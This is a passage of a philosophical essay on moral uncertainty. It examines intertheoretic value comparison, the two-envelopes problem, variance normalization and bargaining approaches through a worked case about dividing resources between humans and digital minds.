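James Hudson, Edward Gracely, and Gustafsson and Torpman in joint work concluded that comparisons of value between moral theories are impossible, and John Broome thinks they are almost always impossible. Broome's reason, quoted in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord 2020), is that each theory values a change in population in its own units, and there may be no way to convert between those units. If the sceptics are right about the worked case, *K* does not exist, and neither do the thresholds of 9 and 810,000 above which humans get nothing.

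MacAskill and colleagues think this argument proves too much, because people make such comparisons all the time. It makes sense to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, or that killing animals is much worse if they have rights than if they don't. A sceptic can answer that these remarks are only about rank, and that Laura has just moved stealing up her list of wrongs. But a ranking doesn't show how much is at stake, so it would not explain why someone unsure about animal rights has reason to avoid factory-farmed chicken even if they think eating it is probably fine.

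In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), Tarsney argues that a few clear cases of comparable theories are enough to justify weighing stakes between those theories. This holds even if there may be no way to settle how the wrong of killing an innocent person on an absolutist theory compares with the value of a life on utilitarianism. A sceptic also cannot easily rely on rules that need no comparisons. Gustafsson argues that the problem with sequences of choices that made him give up My Favourite Theory also affects other rules of this type, including those that equalize the spread of each theory's values.

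### The anchor decides which theory is swamped

Anyone who accepts comparisons between two theories still has to choose an anchor, a difference in value that both count as equally large. Suppose the Average View and the Total View attach the same importance to one extra unit of well-being for one person in a world of *n* people. That unit raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/*n*, so the Average View's values must be multiplied by *n* to match. The table applies this to the move from A to B as an illustration.

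| World in which the views agree | Loss on the Average View | Gain on the Total View | Better option at equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 25 | 200 | B |
| 8 people | 200 | 200 | Tie |
| 10<sup>100</sup> people | 2.5 × 10<sup>101</sup> | 200 | A |

A one-person world seems a natural place to assume that the Total View and the Average View agree, because total and average well-being are equal there. But this assumption gives the Total View much larger stakes in any world with a large population. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers raising the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion at the cost of halving average happiness. If one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, the Total View's stakes are 12 billion times larger, and an agent who follows MEC should increase the population unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure of the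 Average View. Hedden thinks this is crazy. If the views instead agree about a world of 10<sup>100</sup> people, the Average View's stakes are more than 10<sup>89</sup> times larger, and the agent would need to be nearly certain of the Total View to justify the increase.

An anchor of 8 billion people, roughly today's population, makes the Total View's stakes only 1.5 times larger, so the decision would depend on credences. That result is sensible, but it's hard to justify choosing 8 billion except by appealing to the result. MacAskill and colleagues see no non-arbitrary way to pick a population size. Hedden adds that no choice of scale works generally, because for a given fall in average happiness, the Average View swamps the Total View when the population increase is small enough, and the Total View swamps the Average View when the increase is large enough.

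The saturating version of the worked case has the same problem. Suppose moving from the worst division to the best matters equally on both theories. Then *K* is 1, and humans get about 1% of resources under MEC. Suppose instead that giving the first sliver of resources to humans who have nothing matters as much on the human-favouring theory as giving it to digital minds does on the impartialist one. The human-favouring theory's value curve starts about 90,000 times more steeply than a straight line, so *K* is about 90,000. Humans then get 0.0022%, about a 450th as much, which still achieves two-thirds of the maximum value on the human-favouring theory. In the linear version, both assumptions give a *K* of 1 and humans get everything.

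Even infinite stakes depend on the anchor, the value on which two theories are assumed to agree. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. If a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong agrees with utilitarianism about the value of saving a life, Doug seems bound to obey it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the two theories could instead agree about the badness of a lie. Saving a life would then matter infinitely less on the first theory than on utilitarianism, so utilitarianism would have the infinitely larger stakes. They find this anchor less natural, but even a small credence in it can be enough for MEC to favour lying.

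### Common ground

An ordinary human life is an obvious candidate for anchoring the common scale. MacAskill and colleagues describe two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. It seems clear that saving a human matters equally under both. Greaves and Ord used a similar anchor, the value of making an existing person better off, in their estimates for extinction and space settlement.

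Tarsney gives this idea a formula. Clara is certain that pleasure matters and unsure whether beauty does. Her credence that only pleasure matters is *p*. Beauty is measured by the amount of pleasure that would be equally valuable if both mattered. The expected value of an option is its pleasure plus (1 − *p*) times its beauty. Someone certain that human welfare counts and unsure whether digital welfare does can use the same formula, multiplying digital welfare by their credence that it counts and adding the result to human welfare.

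This makes it possible to estimate *K*. Suppose the human-favouring theory is a person-affecting one that values only good lives for eight billion existing people. Suppose also that the whole stock of resources could sustain digital minds with the welfare capacity of a trillion humans, which is the level the median survey participant expected ten years after the creation of the first digital mind. If a human life has the same value on both theories, *K* is a trillion divided by eight billion, or 125. On the saturating curve, humans would get about 0.09% of resources and keep almost 99% of what the person-affecting theory values. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that common ground between the theories can put *K* in a range where humans do well.

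Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested putting two theories on a common scale by finding a set of options on which they agree about the ratios between gaps in value, then treating those gaps as equal across the theories. MacAskill and colleagues show that this gives contradictory answers. Take a prioritarian theory on which the value of a life is the square root of its length in years. On both this theory and utilitarianism, saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. If each person has lived 16 years and would live nine more, saving one is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory. If each has lived 64 years and would live nine more, saving one is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but only about 0.54 on the prioritarian theory. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

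Tarsney looks for shared kinds of reasons instead of shared ratios, but shared reasons can also conflict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone divided between three theories, each with two basic values. The first counts one unit of pleasure as worth one of knowledge, the second counts one unit of knowledge as worth one of beauty, and the third counts one unit of beauty as worth two of pleasure. The three values can't all stay constant across the theories without breaking one of these exchange rates. Tarsney replies that such a person needs some belief that explains why a value is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes the person already has beliefs about how the theories compare, when the sceptic wants a reason to have any.

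When resources are divided, whether there is a common scale of value depends largely on which human-favouring theory is compared with impartialism. A person-affecting view and impartialism both value human well-being, so it can be used to set the scale. A strict property view shares much less with impartialism, and the sceptics are most convincing about this comparison. Someone whose 0.9 credence covers both kinds of human-favouring theory may therefore have a reasonable *K* for one part of it and none for the other.

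### Constructing a scale or discovering one

The philosopher Stefan Riedener thinks morally uncertain people construct comparisons by deliberating about what to do given their uncertainty. In the linear version of the worked case, someone might conclude on reflection that giving everything to humans and giving everything to digital minds are equally appropriate when their credence in impartialism is 0.1. That judgement would make *K* equal 9. If they reached the same conclusion at a credence of 0.01, *K* would be 99.

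MacAskill and colleagues criticize a similar proposal by Ross for getting the explanation backwards. If Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Singer's view of what people in rich countries owe the poor, she should probably donate, but that seems right only because more is at stake if Singer is correct. Such proposals are also hard to apply to digital minds, because few people have a firm view about how someone with given credences should divide resources, and they would turn to MEC to find out. Riedener's position at least avoids mysterious facts about value that hold independently of anyone's deliberation. But if it allows several acceptable scales, as Greaves and Ord think a subjective account would, two reasonable people with identical credences could give humans very different shares.

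MacAskill and colleagues defend a universal scale instead. They draw on work by Brent Mundy, who argued that mass is a basic property of objects and that one object is heavier than another because of the masses they have. On this view, everything could be twice as massive as it is now while the mass relations between objects stayed the same. If choiceworthiness is also a basic property, two moral theories can agree on all the ratios between options while one has twice as much at stake throughout. MacAskill and colleagues call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other.

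For example, someone who has always given family extra weight might come to think that everyone counts equally. They could decide that family never had special value, so relatives matter only as much as strangers always did. Or they could decide that everyone deserves the concern they used to reserve for family. The two resulting theories rank every option identically, but much more is at stake under the second. Someone who once gave human welfare 1,000 times the weight of digital welfare faces the same choice if they come to weigh the two equally. The stakes for digital minds are 1,000 times larger if they raise the weight of digital welfare to the old human level than if they lower the weight of human welfare to the old digital level.

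On this view, choosing a value for *K* means deciding which versions of each theory are plausible. MacAskill and colleagues recommend using the ordinary methods of ethics, including intuitions about cases and a preference for changing one's beliefs as little as possible. The view explains what a comparison between theories is but offers only modest help in finding one. When they do find one, they are willing to accept swamping. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This hypothesis dominated the calculation, but nobody would have argued that the end of the world must therefore be less bad than it seemed. The example is a good reply to anyone who rejects a well-supported *K* just because it is large. But a death is equally bad whether or not Teller was right, so the two hypotheses share a unit of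 value, and moral theories may not.

### Bounded and unbounded views of the future

The anchor also matters to anyone unsure whether the value of the future has a ceiling. On an unbounded view, more resources can keep adding value without limit, whereas on a bounded view, value approaches a maximum. In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of MacAskill's series *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider both kinds of view and ask how hard it is to reach a near-best future, one at least 90% as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve. They call a view "easygoing" if many different futures would qualify and "fussy" if few would. They find it surprisingly difficult to construct an easygoing view and conclude that most plausible views are fussy. So even if value has a ceiling, a merely pleasant future may fall well short of the best one.

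Even if the target is narrow on both views, missing it could matter much more on one than on the other. Suppose, again for illustration, that future resources are a billion times what humanity uses today. On the unbounded view, value is proportional to resources. On the bounded view, *x* times today's resources have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1), so today's resources already achieve half the maximum. If the first small gains above nothing have the same value on both views, a billion times as much is at stake over the whole range on the unbounded view. If the whole range has the same value on both views instead, the step from nothing to today's resources is worth half of that value on the bounded view and a billionth of it on the unbounded one. Whether humans keep what they have now then matters 500 million times as much on the bounded view.

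### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose helping a digital mind has an even chance of doing four times as much good as helping a human, and otherwise does a quarter as much. Only one of them can receive help.

| | Digital mind gains more | Digital mind gains less | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare as the unit: human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human welfare as the unit: digital mind | 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 |
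| Digital welfare as the unit: human | 0.25 | 4 | 2.125 |
| Digital welfare as the unit: digital mind | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One should help the digital mind if human welfare is the unit, but the human if digital welfare is the unit, even though the probabilities and ratios are the same. This resembles a puzzle about two envelopes of money, in which a naive calculation always favours swapping the envelope one holds for the other. Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* has a version with one human and two elephants, in which the side one doesn't plan to help always seems to be worth 5/4 as much as the side one does.

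The table gives opposite answers because changing the unit changes how much is at stake in each possibility. With human welfare fixed, the difference between the options is 3 if the digital mind gains more and 0.75 if it gains less. With digital welfare fixed, these figures are reversed. Multiplying a ratio by its probability is therefore not enough to compare the options. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* describes a case in which hedonism is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, spending on animals does 500 times as much good as spending on human health. If it is false, health spending does 1,000 units of good and animal spending does 1. Health spending has the higher expected value once the two possibilities are on a common scale.

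MichaelStJules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues for holding the value of human welfare fixed on the common scale. People know how bad suffering is from their own experience, and learning how many neurons produce it would not make it hurt less. They understand the suffering of other beings only by comparison with their own. Someone who discovered that ice is water would learn that the world contains more water than they had thought, but would not change their mind about how useful water is. In the same way, discovering that a computer can suffer would show that there is more suffering in the world, but would not change how much human suffering matters.

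Using digital welfare as the fixed unit also fails outright if digital minds might feel nothing. Holden Karnofsky made the same point about chickens in 2018. If chickens are equally likely to count 1% as much as humans or not at all, then with human welfare as the unit, a chicken has an expected weight of 0.5%. Helping 300,000 chickens is then better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 is not. If a chicken's welfare is the unit instead, a human is worth 100 chickens in the first case and astronomically or infinitely many in the second, so no number of chickens could outweigh the humans.

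Human experience does not settle every comparison. MichaelStJules allows that someone may be unsure whether a given pain matters twice or half as much as a given frustrated preference, so the problem can return even within a single human life. He also finds his solution less convincing for comparing person-affecting views with total utilitarianism, because they may base value on fundamentally different things. The solution therefore works better for doubts about how much digital minds feel than for doubts about whether humans have a special claim.

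Uncertainty about *K* raises the same problem. Suppose someone is 99% sure that *K* is 1 and 1% sure that it is a million. If they fix the human-favouring scale, the average *K* is about 10,000, and humans get 0.009% on the saturating curve. If they fix the impartialist scale, they must average 1/*K* instead, which gives about 0.99, and humans get 1%. On a universal scale, either result could be correct, depending on which theory has versions with such different stakes.

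### When the doubt is about sentience

Roughly 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. Suppose a utilitarian is certain that all suffering counts but only 1% confident that insects feel anything. Suppose also that each insect, if it can feel, has a ten-thousandth of a human's capacity for welfare. The expected welfare at stake for insects then equals that of 10<sup>13</sup> humans, or 1,250 times the human population. Insects would still outweigh humans even if the utilitarian's confidence fell to one in 100,000.

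Only one moral theory is involved here, so there is no *K* to dispute. The large stakes come from multiplying the number of insects by a probability and a capacity for welfare. Rescaling whole theories cannot reduce the insects' share relative to the human one, because both are on the same scale. Giving each theory a representative would not reduce it either, because this utilitarian's only representative would side with the insects.

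Doubts about digital minds can be moral or empirical, and both kinds can lead to the same expected values. Suppose a stock of resources would produce 1 unit of human welfare if it all went to humans and 1,000 units of digital welfare if it all went to digital minds, with linear returns to both. One decision-maker has a credence of 0.9 in a utilitarianism that counts only humans and 0.1 in one that also counts digital minds. Another is certain that all felt welfare counts but has a credence of only 0.1 that digital minds feel anything. If a unit of human welfare has the same value under both of the first decision-maker's theories, then for both decision-makers, giving everything to digital minds has an expected value of 100 and giving everything to humans has an expected value of 1.

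If each theory's range of values is made equal, the division of resources depends on whether one classifies the same doubt as moral or empirical. If the doubt is moral, the digital stakes shrink to match the human ones, so the theory with a credence of 0.9 outweighs the one with 0.1 and humans get everything. If it is empirical, there is only one theory, so the values of 100 and 1 keep their ratio and digital minds get everything.

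Uncertainty about consciousness is hard to class as purely empirical or purely moral. MichaelStJules treats the question of which beings have experiences like ours as empirical, even though theories of consciousness differ radically about what an experience is. That seems right for someone who knows what they value but is unsure where it occurs. The question is still empirical even though there is no decisive test for feeling in a computer. But whether welfare consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants is a moral question, as is whether goals matter in a system that has no feelings.

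The boundary is least clear if illusionists are right that consciousness, as people usually conceive of it, does not exist. Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied which beings might matter morally, describes spraining an ankle, noticing nothing for five seconds and then feeling a rush of pain. He hopes fish never experience anything like that pain, whatever it turns out to be. If it is a cluster of brain processes, and a computer has some of them, the remaining question may be which of those processes matter, and more facts about the computer might not answer it.

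A decision-maker who is unsure about both the facts and the right moral theory can first use the empirical probabilities to work out each option's expected value under each theory, and then deal with the disagreement between theories. Suppose digital minds certainly have goals, but there is only a 20% chance that they feel anything. Giving all the resources to digital minds has an expected value of 200 on a theory that counts only feelings and 1,000 on one that counts satisfied goals. Giving the same resources to humans has an expected value of 1 on either theory. Even if the decision-maker is deeply unsure which theory is true, giving everything to digital minds has the higher expected value on both, so humans get nothing however the theories are rescaled.

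## Variance normalization

Someone who can't find a common scale for two theories can still build one by normalization, which means rescaling the theories so that some measure of the spread of their values is equal. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares several such measures and argues for variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean.

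The procedure starts with a set of options. For each theory *i*, the decision-maker works out the mean *m*<sub>i</sub> and the standard deviation *s*<sub>i</sub> (the square root of the variance) of the values it assigns to those options. They then replace the choiceworthiness of each option *A* with

(*c*<sub>i</sub>(*A*) − *m*<sub>i</sub>) / *s*<sub>i</sub>

and apply MEC to the new values. Subtracting the mean never changes which option wins, because it shifts all of a theory's values by the same amount. Only the division matters.

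MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally credible theories. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. Before normalization, C wins with an expected choiceworthiness of 50, against 49.5 for B. But the second theory's numbers are larger only because of an arbitrary choice of unit. Its standard deviation is about 45, and the first theory's is about 4.5. If we divide each theory's scores by its standard deviation, without subtracting the mean for simplicity, B scores 2.0 on both theories, while A and C each score 2.2 on one and 0 on the other. B now wins because it is nearly the best option on both theories.

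If the only options are the possible divisions of resources, the stakes ratio *K* cancels out in the worked case. Multiplying all the impartialist values by *K* also multiplies their standard deviation by *K*, so the normalized values are the same whether *K* is 1 or a trillion.

### Equal say

Variance normalization is meant to satisfy what the article calls the principle of equal say, which is that theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over decisions. The two anchors that let the Average View or the Total View settle almost every choice both violate this principle. So does a scale that lets a near-absolute ban on lying, held with a credence of only 0.0001%, rule out a lie that would save billions of people.

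Sepielli objects that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. A voter can complain about a missing ballot, but Kantian ethics is not wronged when other theories outweigh it. Someone might have too little credence in Kantian ethics, but that is a different mistake. If little is at stake according to a theory, the calculation should presumably reflect that.

How serious Sepielli's objection is depends on the purpose of normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes: describing how theories really compare, deliberately replacing the true comparison because following it gives high-stakes theories too much influence, and supplying a scale where no true comparison exists. MacAskill and colleagues defend only the third. If there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, rescaling cannot misrepresent it, so the objection fails. But the objection fully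 applies to anyone who believes that *K* really is a million and normalizes to avoid swamping, because they are normalizing for the second purpose.

Normalization gives strange results as a description of how theories compare. MacAskill and colleagues return to their two forms of utilitarianism, the first counting only humans and the second all sentient creatures. On both theories, a world of 100 humans is worth 100 and an empty world is worth 0. Adding 800 animals to the 100 humans, each animal half as valuable as a human, leaves the value at 100 on the first theory and raises it to 500 on the second. Equalizing the theories' ranges over these three worlds reduces the value of the 100 humans on the second theory from 100 to 20, and equalizing the variances reduces it to about 22. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would therefore also have to believe that humans matter much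 less than they had thought. The same would be true of someone who came to believe that digital minds matter.

In another of the book's examples, Meursault gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops believing in the value of art, then in the value of other people's welfare, and finally in the value of his own happiness. Less seems to be at stake on each successive view. But if the spread of value is always the same, his own happiness must become more important each time he stops valuing something else, until he stops valuing it too.

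MacAskill and colleagues therefore keep comparable theories on their shared scale and normalize the group as a whole against any theory outside it. For example, a strict property view could be normalized against a person-affecting view and impartialism as a pair.

### Range or variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed an earlier normalization rule in 2000. It treats each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad, much like an election in which every voter scores the candidates from 0 to 10. Sepielli called the rule arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar point about comparing people's preferences, suggesting a rule that in effect equalizes the gap between the average option and the worst.

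Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both alternatives because each treats a theory and its mirror image differently. Suppose most options are good and a few are terrible on one theory, while most are bad and a few are wonderful on its mirror image. Neither seems to deserve more influence, but equalizing the gap between best and average gives more to the first, and equalizing the gap between average and worst gives more to the second.

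Lockhart's range rule treats mirror images alike, but it has trouble with theories that sort nearly all options into two groups. In the article's example, Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which an action is either permissible or absolutely wrong. She has a 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value can't rise above that of ten billion happy lives or fall below that of ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range over all possible options, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

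This example counts against equalizing ranges over all possible options. Lockhart instead equalized them within each decision. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, his version follows the theory with a credence of 0.99.

Variance normalization can give Sophie the sensible answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. Its standard deviation is then half its range, so lying is 2 normalized units worse than not lying. Suppose also that the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is 100 lives and the lie would save four people, a gain of 0.04 units. Weighted by credence, the expected gain from lying is 0.0396 units and the expected loss is 0.02.

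That margin is unsafe because variance squares distances from the average, so rare extremes can increase it greatly. If one option in a trillion differs from the average by ten billion lives, that alone makes the standard deviation at least 10,000 lives. The case for lying then falls below 0.0004, and absolutism again outweighs it. Variance normalization helps Sophie only if the most extreme options are extraordinarily rare.

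### Two arguments for variance

Because examples alone could not show that variance is the best measure, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments. The first starts with uniform theories, on which every option is equally good. These never affect a decision, so one way to measure another theory's influence is by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. If there are *n* options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the uniform theories form a straight line through that space. The ordinary distance from the point to the line is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values, so giving every theory the same distance means giving every theory the same variance.

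The result depends on the definition of distance. If distance is the largest difference along any one coordinate, the same argument supports equalizing the range. If it is the sum of the differences along all coordinates, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. The article favours ordinary Euclidean distance because it treats all directions alike, but concedes that this choice is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

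The second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one extra vote decides an election when nothing is known about the other votes. Here the extra vote is a tiny increase in credence in one theory. The chance that this increase reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference in value that the theory assigns them. If a theory's influence is its chance of being decisive, theories have equal influence only when the average difference between pairs of options is the same for each theory.

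But changing a decision matters more when the gap between the options is large. Multiplying the chance of being decisive by the size of the improvement gives the square of the gap, and the average squared gap between pairs of options is proportional to the variance. Variance is the only measure that both arguments support, and the article tentatively concludes that it is the best. The second argument also needs assumptions about ignorance, for example that the chance of one option being available doesn't depend on which others are.

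### The normalized worked case

In the worked case, let the options be all possible human shares *h* from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The impartialist value 1 − *h* and the linear human-favouring value *h* then both have a standard deviation of 0.289, because they are the same set of numbers in reverse order. Normalization therefore makes *K* equal to 1, so all the resources go to whichever theory has more than half the credence. Humans get everything at a credence of 0.9 in the human-favouring theory, and nothing at 0.49. My Favourite Theory gives the same result when there are only two theories and both values are linear.

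On the saturating curve, range normalization also gives a *K* of 1, so humans again get about 1% of resources. Variance normalization gives them 9.3%. The standard deviation of the human-favouring values is only 0.0033, because 99% of the divisions give humans more than 1% of resources, and the values for those divisions all lie between 0.9989 and 1. Dividing by such a small number makes the human-favouring range about 87 times as large as the impartialist one, so *K* is about 0.0115 in the earlier formula for the human share. These results, like all those for the worked case, are illustrative.

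Variance normalization therefore scales up a theory on which most divisions are almost equally good. One defence is that the choice of division rarely matters much on such a theory, so the theory should get more weight when it does. But the extra resources do very little good on that theory. Raising the human share from 1% to 9.3% increases the value on the human-favouring theory from 0.9989 to 0.9999, and lowers the value on the impartialist theory from 0.99 to 0.907.

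The saturating curve also protects humans when the credences are less favourable to them. If the credence in impartialism is 0.9 instead of 0.1, humans still get about 1% under variance normalization, compared with 0.11% under range normalization.

### One decision or all decisions

The normalization described so far is the narrow form, which uses only the options in the decision at hand. The broad form averages each theory's variance over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each one is, and uses the resulting scale for every decision.

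Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad form, partly because every narrow method can lead to cycles. Their proof uses three theories and three options.

| Option | First theory (credence 0.4) | Second theory (credence 0.3) | Third theory (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method makes the gap between them the same size for every theory, so the option with more credence behind it wins. The decision-maker should therefore choose B over A (with 0.7 of the credence behind B), C over B (0.7 behind C) and A over C (0.6 behind A).

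Two theories are not enough to produce such a cycle, but a related inconsistency appears in the worked case. When the only possible human shares are 9.3% and 100%, narrow normalization selects 100%, because the human-favouring theory has a credence of 0.9. When all the other shares are also available, it selects 9.3%.

The second and more important reason to use the broad form is that it allows one decision to have higher stakes than another under the same theory. Whether to lie may be a minor decision under utilitarianism and a serious one under Kantian ethics, but narrow normalization gives the decision the same spread under both.

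MacAskill and Ord, who co-wrote the article, tentatively reached the opposite conclusion in their book with Bykvist. The three argue there that the broad form is almost impossible to use, because one would need to know how an option compares with everything one might ever choose. They also think that inconsistent choices are less worrying when the theories are incomparable, since such choices don't misrepresent any fact about the stakes. The article's reply to the practical worry is that it aims to say which choices are correct, and that how to find them is a separate matter.

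The two forms can give very different results for humans and digital minds. Suppose that 1 decision in 100 is a division like the worked case, and that the variance in each of the other 99 is 1 on both theories. On the same scale, let the difference between the best and worst division be 1 on the human-favouring theory and *K* on the impartialist one. The average variance on the impartialist theory is then

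0.99 + 0.01 × *K*²/12.

When *K* is small, the ordinary decisions account for almost all of the standard deviation, and normalization changes little. When *K* is large, the standard deviation grows almost in proportion to *K*, so the normalized stakes ratio levels off at about 34.5. The table shows the effect with the usual credences of 0.9 and 0.1.

| *K* before normalization | *K* after broad normalization | Human share, linear | Human share, saturating, without normalization | Human share, saturating, with broad normalization |
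|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 32.6 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 34.5 | 0 | 0.009% | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 34.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.17% |

On the saturating curve, humans keep 0.17% of resources however large *K* becomes, and that share achieves more than 99% of the value possible under the human-favouring theory. With linear values, humans lose everything once the normalized ratio exceeds 9, and the cap is too high to prevent this. The cap still protects them against fanaticism, because they would keep everything at any *K* if the credence in impartialism were below about 2.8%.

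The cap on the normalized ratio rises as these divisions become rarer. If only 1 decision in 10,000 is of this kind, the ratio can reach about 346 and the human share on the saturating curve can fall to 0.05%. At one in a million, the limits are about 3,460 and 0.016%. A choice about how to divide most of the resources humanity will ever control might be even rarer, so broad normalization protects human interests least in the decisions where that protection may matter most.

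The assumption about the human-favouring theory is just as important. A difference of 1 between the best and worst division means that giving humans nothing is only one standard deviation worse than giving them everything, measured by ordinary decisions. That is implausibly small for a theory on which humans have a special claim. If the difference is 4 instead, humans get everything in the linear version, however large *K* is. If the division is overwhelmingly important on both theories, it accounts for nearly all the variance on both, and the broad result approaches the narrow one, which is 100% with linear values and 9.3% on the saturating curve.

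### Which options count, and how much

Both forms require a decision about how to weight the options. MacAskill and colleagues show why with an example of four options. One theory scores them 18, 16, 6 and 0, and the other scores them 10, 4, 4 and 22, so both sets of values have a variance of 54. Counting the last option twice, because it can be carried out in two ways, changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory then loses influence, although nothing morally important has changed.

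Their solution is a measure, which assigns each option a size, with all the sizes adding up to 1. When an option splits in two, the new options share its size, so the variance stays the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's fundamental prior as the measure, which is the set of probabilities they would assign to options before having any evidence. This prior never changes, so a theory does not gain or lose influence as the decision-maker learns about the world. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether there is any principled way to choose a measure.

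The 9.3% share in the worked case depends on giving equal weight to every value of *h*, which puts 90% of the weight on divisions in which humans get more than a tenth of resources. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude might instead give equal weight to each tenfold step between a millionth and 1. The tiny shares at which human welfare changes quickly then count for much more, the standard deviation of the human-favouring values rises to 0.29, and the human share falls to about 0.8%. With linear values the weighting makes no difference, because *h* and 1 − *h* always have the same standard deviation.

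Broad normalization can also be circular. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which trains simulated agents on versions of the trolley problem, uses a form of it that averages each theory's variance over the situations the agent encounters. Those situations depend on the agent's policy, which depends on how much influence each theory has, which in turn depends on the variances. The variances stabilized in the paper's experiments, but it also describes a case in which they cannot. A fundamental prior would avoid this circularity, but no one can say what theirs is.

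A measure also lets variance normalization handle some theories on which value has no upper or lower limit. Range normalization cannot handle any of them, because an infinite range cannot be made equal to a finite one. But the variance is finite only if extreme values become rare quickly enough. Suppose that each time *K* increases tenfold, divisions with stakes that large become a thousandth as common. Their contribution to the variance then shrinks tenfold at each step, and the total is finite. If they become only a tenth as common, their contribution grows tenfold at each step, so the total is infinite and there is no finite standard deviation to divide by. This could easily happen with an impartialist theory that has unlimited stakes, since nobody knows how quickly the probability of ever larger digital populations declines.

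### Options nobody would choose

Under normalization, an option that is bad on every theory can also change the decision. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant-making programme and is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient beings do. He receives four applications.

| Proposal | Value if all sentient beings count | Value if only humans count |
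|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with randomly chosen chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Disease eradication and cash transfers are both better than the migraine research on either theory. Yet if Abdullah gives the theories equal credence and equalizes their variances, including the migraine proposal changes what he should fund from disease eradication to cash transfers. The proposal raises the standard deviation on the all-species theory from 4.1 to 28.4, so the normalized differences between the other options on that theory shrink to about a seventh of their previous size. The standard deviation on the humans-only theory barely changes. Adding the proposal also reverses the decision if he equalizes the theories'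 ranges instead of their variances.

The same thing happened in the simulated trolley problems. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* gave agents the option of triggering a "doomsday" that would harm a large number of people. No agent triggered it, but the option increased the variance under utilitarianism more than under the rival deontological theory, and the agent then often let the trolley hit the larger group instead of diverting it.

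Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the variance only over the Pareto frontier, the options that cannot be improved on one theory without making things worse on another. This excludes the migraine research, so its arrival can no longer affect Abdullah's choice. The broad form alone stops the result from depending on which applications arrive, but the set of all possible options may still contain many that nobody should choose, and these would also affect the scale.

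In the worked case, every division is on the frontier, because any gain for humans is a loss for digital minds. But a decision-maker could also destroy all the resources, which has a value of 0 on both theories. If this option gets 1% of the weight, the human share under narrow variance normalization falls from 9.3% to 1.7%. Destruction is far worse than almost any division on the saturating curve, so including it greatly increases the spread of the human-favouring values. Dividing by that larger spread makes the differences between divisions count for less. If the calculation is restricted to the frontier, the human share is 9.3% when every division has equal weight, or 0.8% when every order of magnitude does.

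## Nash bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt developed a procedure that, unlike variance normalization, doesn't require putting moral theories on a common scale. They took it from bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies which deal people will make when several deals would benefit them all. Two people haggling over a house can agree on a price without knowing which of them gets more happiness from a thousand pounds. Perhaps someone torn between moral theories can also decide what to do without comparing how much is at stake according to each theory.

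The bargaining is a metaphor. The decision-maker imagines a representative for each theory, who ranks the options exactly as the theory does, and works out what deal the representatives would reach. Each side's gains count from a disagreement point *D*, which in a real negotiation is whatever happens if the talks fail. On theory *i*, the gain from option *A* is

*g*<sub>i</sub>(*A*) = *c*<sub>i</sub>(*A*) − *c*<sub>i</sub>(*D*).

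The decision-maker rules out any option that is worse than disagreement on some theory, and from the rest chooses the one with the highest value of

*g*<sub>1</sub>(*A*)<sup>*p*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *g*<sub>2</sub>(*A*)<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × *g*<sub>n</sub>(*A*)<sup>*p*<sub>n</sub></sup>,

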